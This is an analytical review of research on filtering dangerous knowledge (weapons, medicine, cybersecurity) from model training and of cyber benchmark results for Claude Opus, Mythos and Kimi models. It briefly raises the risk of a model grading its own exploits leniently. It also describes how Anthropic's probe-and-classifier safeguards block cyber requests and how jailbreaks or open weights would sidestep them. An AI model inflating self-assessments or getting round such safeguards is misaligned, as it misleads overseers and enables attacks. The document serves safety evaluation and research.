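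### Anthropic's weapons-data filter

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of classifier before choosing one. They had no labelled documents for the tests, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate harmful and harmless ones. Claude, prompted with a set of rules, distinguished the two best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole pretraining corpus.

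The team then combined the two classifiers, using Claude to check the small model's decisions. A language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Claude had been the best classifier on the synthetic documents, so a high score on them was a poor predictor of how well a filter would work on real web pages. The team used the small model alone.

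They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter, and tested them on WMDP. The filter cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, yet Anthropic reports it as a 33% reduction, because a model that knew nothing would still get 25% by guessing. The calculation compares how far each model was above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

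The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Measuring the loss relative to guessing is sensible, since nobody would expect a score below 25%. But the unfiltered model's advantage was small, so slight differences in its score change the percentage a lot. The post gives a margin of 0.4 percentage points for each accuracy. If these margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%.

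The filter caused no significant drop on general knowledge, ordinary prose, code, mathematics, or harmless questions in chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues could have filtered more aggressively, but they chose a threshold that protected these abilities. O'Brien and colleagues accepted more collateral damage, which may be why their models scored closer to chance. Anthropic did not test in its experiment whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

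### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters kept or deleted whole documents, so when a harmless document contained a short passage on the unwanted subject, they had to either keep the passage or lose the rest of the document. A model can learn from such passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes only the relevant words.

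One experiment used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the most closely related field. No large collection of text has every medical word marked, so the researchers made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so the method could mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just its last word.

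Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then tested two methods. One left the medical tokens in the text but never trained the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

In every setting compared, token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. They also gave bad free-form answers, including one that listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips.

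The paper's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". Rathi and Radford measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with placeholders, that was about one seven-thousandth of the computing they had used. For document filtering, it was about one-thirtieth.

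The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the 30-fold figure. Rathi and Radford increased the training data along with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. One seven-thousandth of the compute corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 21 million parameters, but the smallest one they trained had 61 million, so the figure seems to depend on extending their trend below the range they measured. Token filtering was clearly far more effective, but the true multiple could be quite different from 7,000.

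The figure also does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing to restore the knowledge. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. This advantage over unlearning is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the two studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. Rathi and Radford tested how well models predicted text, which also improves when a model learns only the style of medical papers.

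Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse, although earlier work on offensive language had suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad material to learn to reject it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

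### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the documents removed by filtering to make a model worse at predicting medical text. Ordinary pretraining adjusts a model to make the next token in a text more probable. After every 50 such steps, they took one step that made the tokens in a medical document less probable. This method, called gradient ascent, often damages a finished model's general abilities. Here ordinary training continued between these steps, which probably helped to repair the damage.

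They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus (measured in tokens) and used the most medical quarter of the removed text for the reversed steps. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens for four model sizes.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
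|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model per setting and used gentler reversed steps at the largest size. DETER slightly worsened general text prediction and reduced performance in biology more. At the two largest sizes, it harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did, but at the smallest size it did more harm than either.

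In absolute terms, the protection was still very weak. The smaller figure, 100,000 tokens, is about the length of one novel, and 2.09 million is about twenty novels. The larger figure is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small. On medical questions, the benefit over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million, but the two tests used very different standards for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were small and had never trained specifically on medical papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style of such papers. Recovering the ability to answer expert questions takes much more training. A claim that a filter is "20 times" or "ten times" stronger therefore means little unless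 the reader knows which test was used.

### Can developers separate hacking from programming?

These experiments all removed subjects that consist largely of facts, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest is why filtering worked. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model can't easily learn it once those documents are removed. Filtering out offensive language has worked less well, because being rude requires no special knowledge.

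Hacking requires both facts and general skill. Some of these facts are as specific as any in virology, such as the details of a known flaw or an established technique for turning a memory error into control of a program. A filter could probably remove much of this material. But finding a flaw in unfamiliar code depends heavily on general programming skill, which a model learns from ordinary software, bug reports and debugging advice. No developer who wants a good coding model would delete those.

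One study has tested filtering on cyber text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. They compared filtering with their own method, GRAM, which gives each of these four subjects a small module inside the model. Text on a subject always trains its module and only sometimes trains the rest of the model, so a developer can later switch the module off.

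GRAM removed the targeted subjects and preserved the others about as well as filtering did, but it needed one training run instead of five. In further tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subjects more in larger models, while performance on other subjects fell only slightly. This suggests that a developer can make a model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers without making it much worse at predicting code.

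This result does not show that the model became worse at hacking. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether they could find or exploit a flaw. Models of this size would probably have failed such a test anyway. The cyber text was also limited to academic papers, which contain much less hands-on detail than write-ups of competitions or real attacks.

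Evidence from post-training gives more reason for doubt. Luo and colleagues found that practice on general terminal tasks can make a model better at repairing vulnerabilities. A filter that removed every security document would leave such tasks in place. Rathi and Radford recognise in principle that their classifier, which finds text about a subject, may miss text that builds an ability without mentioning the subject. They also say that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

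Another difficulty is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. In biology, an attacker has to find the right document first, but in hacking the most important document is usually the program under attack, which the model will have whenever it works as an agent.

Attackers would also find it easier to retrain a filtered model on hacking than on dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues rely partly on dangerous biology data being expensive and scarce. Vulnerability records and competition write-ups are free, and Zhuo and colleagues needed only a few hundred successful trajectories to make a model clearly better at hacking challenges. Their model had not been filtered, so a filtered one might need more, but the material is publicly available.

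Filtering could still limit some cyber capabilities. It would probably lower scores on questions about known flaws and tools. It might also leave a model able to crash a program but not to take the harder steps towards controlling it, which depend on specialised techniques that relatively few documents explain. The effect might be largest for small models, which have less general skill to work out these techniques.

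A proper test would pretrain two fairly strong models on data that differs only in whether it includes offensive security documents, then compare them on programming, patching and exploitation. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues did this, and it would be expensive at a useful model size. Anthropic instead tried leaving cyber tasks out of training for its Claude Opus models.

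Even a successful filter would take knowledge away from defenders. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could train the missing material back in without starting again. GRAM serves the same purpose with one model. A company could switch on the cybersecurity module for a hospital's security team and leave it off for everyone else. This works only if the company keeps control of the model.

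### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make AI models safer are also building better tools for censors. A filter that can remove virology from training data can also remove accounts of a massacre. The methods work equally well for any purpose, so how they are used depends on who decides what counts as harmful. Ball and Hackemann think filtering before pretraining changes a model more deeply than any later method, because the model can't repeat what it never read unless someone supplies it afterwards.

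Chinese AI companies already remove "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of keywords that conflict with official values, according to a 2024 Financial Times report cited by Ball and Hackemann. The effects can spread unintentionally to other countries. Several studies have found that Western models give censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text in that language has passed through state control.

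Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think it prevents serious harm. They call for competition between models, better auditing and more public education, and they ask researchers to consider how others might use their work.

Filtering research probably adds only a little to a censor's power. Governments used keyword lists long before *Deep Ignorance*, and one that can give orders to AI companies doesn't need a new paper to make them filter their data. Ball and Hackemann themselves rate pretraining filters as the hardest of the methods to misuse, because they require huge amounts of computing power and access to the whole training process. A censor would also face the weaknesses of filtering, since someone who pastes a banned article into the prompt can still discuss it with the model, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it on the missing history.

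These replies don't fully answer the objection. Most people will never notice that a subject is missing, so they won't think to supply it. Better classifiers could remove a point of view, whereas a keyword list can only remove names and phrases. Ball and Hackemann cite Anthropic's filter as an example of work that makes this easier. Token filtering might make the removal harder to notice, because a document could stay in the corpus without its unwelcome sentences.

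The strongest protection would be for developers to publish what they remove and how they choose it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code, but not the documents they deleted. They also reviewed public statements by several leading AI companies that say they filter harmful material out of pretraining data. None of the companies gave precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the results.

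## Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5: leaving cyber tasks out of training

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, has tried a milder way to limit hacking skill than filtering training data. In 2026 it left cyber tasks out of the training of some of its Opus models, which it sells to the general public. It also makes a stronger class of model called Mythos, which it releases in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the form for general use, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos as the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has published results for both the Opus and Mythos classes on the same hacking tests, so outsiders can compare them.

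### What Anthropic said about each model

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after deciding to restrict access to its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview. According to ITPro, the company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, which means weakening them more than the model's other skills. A developer could do this by removing data, unlearning, or rewarding the model for other things. Anthropic does not appear to have published its method or any results from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without that method.

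It is therefore hard to tell whether the experiments worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), thezvi judged Opus 4.7 more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at hacking. A modest reduction in cyber capabilities would fit both that judgment and the CyberGym scores. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, while Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. (Anthropic first reported 67% for Opus 4.6 but revised the figure when it released Opus 4.7 because it had changed how it ran the test.) The similar scores could also mean that the rest of Opus 4.7's training did little for this skill.

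Anthropic described a simpler policy for the next two models. It wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks" and had done the same with Opus 4.8. The cyber section of Opus 4.8's system card, published in May, does not mention this, so the claim about Opus 4.8 rests on one sentence that Anthropic published two months later.

The wording also varies for Opus 5. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. A developer that intentionally avoids such tasks presumably looks for them and removes them, while one that doesn't deliberately train on them might leave in any that were included by accident. Anthropic has not said how it defined a cyber task or whether anyone searched the training data for such tasks.

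### Leaving out tasks without filtering text

A "task" here most naturally means an exercise used in post-training, such as a reinforcement-learning environment where the model has to break into a program. Leaving out such exercises is a much smaller step than filtering security text from pretraining, the way Anthropic's researchers filtered text about weapons in the experiment described earlier. Opus 5's pretraining data could still have included every advisory, patch and competition write-up on the public web.

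Anthropic describes the model's training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It cleaned and filtered this data with methods including deduplication and classification, but does not mention a filter for cyber material. The policy therefore tests what happens when a strong model gets no deliberate practice at hacking, but provides little evidence about a model that has never read about hacking.

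The boundary between cyber tasks and ordinary programming is also unclear. An exercise in which a model finds and fixes the cause of a crash in a C program could count as either. A company that wants to sell a good coding model has a strong reason to keep such exercises in training.

### How the tests separate finding from exploiting

Anthropic ran the tests below without its usual safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what they would do for an ordinary customer.

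Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation takes its name and programs from the Google service described earlier. It uses about 830 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds input into a program, from 228 open-source projects. The model receives an entry point and has to find a flaw and then exploit it, without the description of the flaw that CyberGym provides. The task is easier than real vulnerability research in one respect, because Anthropic chose entry points for which it already had a crashing input, so there was always a flaw to find.

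A crash caused by a memory error earns 0.2 points. Higher scores require more control over what the program writes to memory and where, and the full 1.0 requires taking over the order in which the program runs its instructions. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%. But Opus 5 reached 1.0 on only four targets and 0.8 on another six, while Mythos 5 reached 1.0 on 13.

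Each model fully exploited fewer than 2% of the targets. If they were equally good at this, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 about one time in 20. The OSS-Fuzz results are good evidence that the two models find flaws equally well, but only moderate evidence that Mythos 5 is better at exploiting them.

The Firefox test gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic took 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla has since fixed. The model receives the crashes, chooses a promising one and tries to build an exploit that copies a secret file. Each category gets five attempts, 250 in total. A full exploit scores 1.0, and gaining control of a register, a small data store inside the processor, scores 0.5.

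Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 131 of 250 attempts (52.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 88.4% for Mythos 5. The test runs only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an exploit that succeeds in the test would not be enough to attack a Firefox user.

The partial scores in this test show that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at the first steps of exploitation. Opus 5 got at least as far as register control in 87.2% of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%. But of the attempts that got that far, it turned only 60% into full exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic misreads the test as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, which the test doesn't measure because the model starts with the crashes.

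ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon test on which Kimi K3 never got its own code to run, measures these intermediate steps in more detail. The model gets a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that repairs it, which shows where the flaw is. It can earn up to 16 "flags" for steps ranging from reaching the flawed code to running its own code. The grader repeats each exploit with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing a memory address that happened to work once.

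Anthropic tested each model on the 41 flaws, five times per flaw in each of two modes. In one mode, the model worked until it stopped on its own. In the other, the software prompted it to keep trying if it gave up early. Over 410 runs per model, Opus 5 got its own code to run 99 times, Mythos 5 did so 132 times, and Opus 4.8 did so twice.

The table combines results from the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The ExploitBench column gives the average number of flags in the mode with reminders.

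| Model | OSS-Fuzz: flaw found | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | Firefox: at least partial | Firefox: full exploit | ExploitBench: flags out of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.7 | not given | 0 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3.66 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 5.56 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 10.14 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 86.8% | 70.8% | 9.90 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 10.80 |

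(Anthropic ran ExploitBench three times per flaw for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and five times for the others.)

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview gives the clearest sign that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. Opus 5 found flaws in slightly more of the OSS-Fuzz targets than the older Mythos Preview, but it completed a third as many exploits there and was clearly worse at completing them in Firefox. If both abilities came from one skill, the model that was better at one should usually be better at the other.

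### Longer attacks

The Opus 5 card also reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, built by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere. The model receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an exploit. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six, as thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5*. Mythos 5 apparently makes better use of extra time. The scores depend partly on whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and each model judged this for its own exploits. A model that judged its own work leniently would score too high.

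CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network with monitoring and simulated employees. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have read the solutions. Opus 5 scored 33.7% on the nine challenges that Anthropic used, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Reliably completing one more challenge would raise a model's score by 11 points, so Opus 5 is about one challenge ahead of Opus 4.8 and about one behind Mythos 5.

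The UK AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from inside, and found a much smaller gap. On "The Last Ones", an office network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, a result the institute considered comparable to those of both Mythos models.

No model has completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but averaged fewer steps than the Mythos models. On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, it captured three of five flags in its best attempts. It averaged more steps there than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished that range.

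The institute judged that Opus 5 and the Mythos models were similarly capable of attacking a small company network with weak security once they had access. But in the ranges, software records signs of an intrusion and no one responds to them, so the results don't show how the models would do against an alert security team.

The ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real companies, including outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker can use many of these without building a new exploit for a memory error, which is probably why Opus 5 keeps up with Mythos 5 on the ranges but not on the Firefox test. Leaving out cyber tasks may have held back Opus 5's exploit development, but the model can still break into a badly run network, which many real attackers would find more useful than an exploit for a browser engine.

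### Whether general training explains the improvement

Anthropic released Opus 5 eight weeks after Opus 4.8. Opus 5 produced a full exploit in six times the share of Firefox attempts that Opus 4.8 did, and found flaws in twice the share of OSS-Fuzz targets. The stated policy was the same for both models, so a change in policy can't explain the improvement. Anthropic attributes the improvement to Opus 5 being more capable in general. Consistent with this, the company reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering.

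A comparison with OpenAegis supports the same conclusion. OpenAegis, which Yang and colleagues trained specifically to trigger vulnerabilities, solved 58.1% of CyberGym's tasks. Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic had no cyber tasks in its training, solved 78.8%. The two teams used different software, and Opus 4.8 is probably a much more capable model overall. Still, a strong general model can evidently outperform a weaker one that has had a lot of targeted training.

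Opus 5 could have gained security skill in several other ways that would not break the policy. One is through public discussion of the tested flaws in its pretraining data. The model's knowledge extends to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the Firefox test, and the V8 flaws were also recent. Opus 5 improved much less on the private CyScenarioBench than on Firefox or ExploitBench, as one would expect if its pretraining data included discussion of some of the flaws. But CyScenarioBench has few challenges and tests a different skill, and exploiting a flaw takes much more than knowing about it, so this exposure probably explains only part of the rise.

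The synthetic data is another possible explanation. Anthropic does not say which models generated it. If some came from a Mythos model working on ordinary programming problems, Opus 5 could have learned habits that also help with exploits, such as checking memory carefully or persisting after a failure. Excluding only cyber tasks would not prevent this kind of transfer, which Luo and colleagues saw with general terminal tasks.

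The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is therefore good evidence that a developer can greatly increase a model's hacking ability without giving it deliberate hacking practice. Security data may still be important, since "general training" here includes all the security text on the web. The policy may also have kept Opus 5 from doing even better, which could be tested only by comparing it with a second version trained on cyber tasks.

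### Whether the omission explains the gap to Mythos 5

Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 mainly at exploitation, where deliberate practice seems most likely to matter. A model can learn to read code from ordinary programming, but it has few chances to learn the last stages of an exploit unless someone trains it on that task, as the *Feyospace-v1* experiment did with some success. A model without such training would plausibly be good at finding flaws but struggle to exploit them.

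Opus 5's strength elsewhere makes this explanation more plausible. It matches or beats Mythos 5 on several general tests. In one task, Anthropic asked each model to speed up a language-model training program that engineers had already optimised. Opus 5 made it 14.2 times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it 8.4 times as fast. A model that was weaker at all difficult technical work would probably not win that comparison.

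But Mythos 5 may differ from Opus 5 in many ways besides the data policy. Fable 5, the general-access form of Mythos 5, costs twice as much as Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but the price suggests that Mythos 5 is larger. A larger model could be better at keeping track of a long exploit even if both models had trained on the same data.

Anthropic also says that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 in biology research, particularly on long autonomous tasks. The company has not said that it left biology tasks out of Opus 5's training. A weakness in long autonomous work could explain the shortfalls in both biology and cyber tasks, and it would fit the ExploitGym result, where Mythos 5 pulled ahead only when the models had more time. But the evidence for a general weakness is mixed, because Opus 5 beats Mythos 5 on some long tasks and loses on others. On a compiler-writing task,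 for example, Opus 5 passed 80.9% of the hard tests and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%.

More fundamentally, leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training can explain the gap between it and Mythos 5 only if Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 on such tasks. Neither the Opus 5 announcement nor the cyber section of its system card describes how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company's statements about Opus 5 may give the impression that Mythos 5 had cyber training, since there would be little point in stressing the policy if it applied to every model.

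The size of the gap also depends on the test. Mythos 5 completed 69% more Firefox exploits than Opus 5, but only 33% more on ExploitBench, and the UK institute found the two about equal at attacking networks. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "substantially behind" at exploitation, which is fair for Firefox and OSS-Fuzz but somewhat too strong for ExploitBench.

A fair test would compare two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in the cyber tasks used in training, much as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic may have made such comparisons privately. If the policy affected only post-training, Anthropic could make them without repeating pretraining.

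### Opus 5.5 and the reliance on safeguards

The gap between the classes closed when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card, and that the company saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of offensive capability.

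In an evaluation of multi-stage attacks reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges, the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of the small Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. The evaluation as described resembles CyScenarioBench. If it is the same test with the same challenges, Opus 5.5 solved twice as many as Opus 5 had two months earlier, and Sonnet 5.5 nearly matched Mythos 5.

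The meaning of this jump depends on whether Anthropic kept its policy of leaving cyber tasks out of training, which the summary of cyber results in the Opus 5.5 card does not cover. If the company kept the policy, general improvement was enough to catch up with the Mythos class, and leaving out cyber tasks delayed this only briefly. If it dropped the policy, cyber training could account for part of the jump, and the result would be weaker evidence about general skill.

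Either way, Anthropic now depends mainly on safeguards to limit what the public can do with its Opus models. Opus 5's safeguards work in two stages. During every conversation, a small program called a probe checks the model's internal activations for signs of harmful cyber work. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anyone can use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, because developers need this to secure their own programs. The safeguards block requests to write exploits or to find flaws in compiled programs, whose source code an attacker often lacks. Security professionals can apply to have some of these restrictions lifted.

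The safeguards have a much larger measured effect than anything Anthropic has reported from its training policy. With them on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and it earned no points on the Firefox test. However, Anthropic measured this on ordinary attempts, and someone trying to get around the safeguards may do better. The model still has the underlying ability, and a successful jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) would expose it. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks and accepted that its classifiers would block more harmless requests.

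One advantage of leaving material out of training is that a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model never learned. This advantage would matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers.

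## Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Beam: removing offensive data from open-weight models

Three developers of open-weight models left offensive security material out of training in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. Tencent, also Chinese, released Hy4 in early November, and the American start-up Reflection published a report on its first model, Beam, the same month. Moonshot also trained a version of its model with the material and published scores for both versions, which Anthropic has not done for Opus 5.

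### What Moonshot took out

K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot increased its post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security content in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This is plausible for mid-training, where the data includes security pages along with everything else, but less so for reinforcement learning, where somebody has to build each task and its check. Still, a team that collects tasks for hundreds of subjects may not look closely at all of them.

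Moonshot removed text as well as tasks, so it seems to have gone further than Anthropic did with Opus 5. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. Maier also points out that the announcement doesn't describe the training data. Outsiders therefore don't know how Moonshot identified security material, how much it deleted, or whether it replaced the deleted tasks with others. If it didn't replace them, the model also had less practice overall.

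### How xdev-bench-hard works

Moonshot measured the effect with xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished test that it built itself. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the target run code that the model chooses. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

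The target's mitigations stay on. These are built-in defences that make a flaw harder to exploit, for example by placing data at unpredictable memory addresses. The goal is therefore much harder than CyberGym's, which is only to crash a program. But the hint saves the model some of the searching an attacker would have to do with an unfamiliar target.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives four of the scores below. The fifth, for a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, comes from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the technology site IT之家. All five are Moonshot's own figures.

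| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

### How much the removal achieved

Without the removal, the new round of training raised the score by 57.2 points over K3's. The removal took back 9.5 of them, or about one-sixth:

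(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17

Even this modest effect may not be real, because the test appears to be small. The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages, since no published account gives the number of tasks. Unless the test has more than about 200 tasks, a score of 33.3% requires the number of tasks to be divisible by three, and 85.7% requires it to be divisible by seven. The other scores fit the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that xdev-bench-hard has 21 tasks, although 42 or 63 would also fit.

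If there are 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by only two. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.66, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about two-thirds of the time. With 42 tasks at the same success rates, the p-value would still be about 0.35, and chance would become an unlikely explanation only with well over 100 tasks.

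Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as independent, although both versions attempted the same tasks. A paired test accounts for this, but the difference is still not statistically significant. In the case most favourable to finding a difference, the released model failed two tasks that the other version solved and solved none that the other version failed. The p-value is then 0.5, the chance of two coin tosses landing on the same side.

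With 21 tasks, a standard 95% interval for the removal's effect runs from a 13-point increase in the score to a 32-point reduction. The data are consistent with both a worthwhile reduction and no effect, so they don't show that the removal failed.

The rise from K3 is much better supported. If K3 solved seven of 21 tasks and the released model solved 17, the p-value is about 0.004. Moonshot's figures are therefore good evidence that exploit skill rose a lot despite the removal, but weak evidence that the removal reduced it.

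Counting the best of three attempts also makes strong models look more alike. Suppose that every task were equally hard and that a model succeeded at each attempt with probability *q*, independently of the others. It would then solve a task within three attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)³

The published scores imply a *q* of about 13% for K3, 43% for the released K3.1 Pro and 54% for the version without the removal. On that scale, the removal took back 12 of the 42 points gained, or more than a quarter. These numbers are only an illustration because real tasks vary in difficulty, but the "one-sixth" figure depends partly on how Moonshot chose to count.

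A larger test such as ExploitGym would settle the matter fairly easily. It contains 869 known flaws, on which Anthropic tested Opus 5, and that is enough for a difference of about four points between the two versions to stand out from chance. IT之家 lists an ExploitGym score of 20.7% for K3.1 Pro, but only for the released model. This is far below the 81.0% that the same model scored on the other exploitation test, so the higher score does not mean that it can exploit four out of five flaws in the software people use.

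### What K3 had already learned

K3 solved a third of the tasks before any new training. Its pretraining data presumably included public advisories, patches and competition write-ups, as any large collection of web text does. Leaving security material out of later training stages can't remove that knowledge. K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't test the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues studied, in which the subject is kept out of all of a model's training data.

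K3.1 Pro may also retain some security knowledge from K3's original mid-training. Moonshot found security content in mid-training data, but it is unclear how this fits with its description of K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. IT之家 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the model's full-attention layers, which relate every token to all the earlier ones, with a type that needs less computation. Developers normally follow such a change with more training on text prediction so that the model can adjust. Moonshot may have cleaned the data for this extra training but left K3's original mid-training unchanged.

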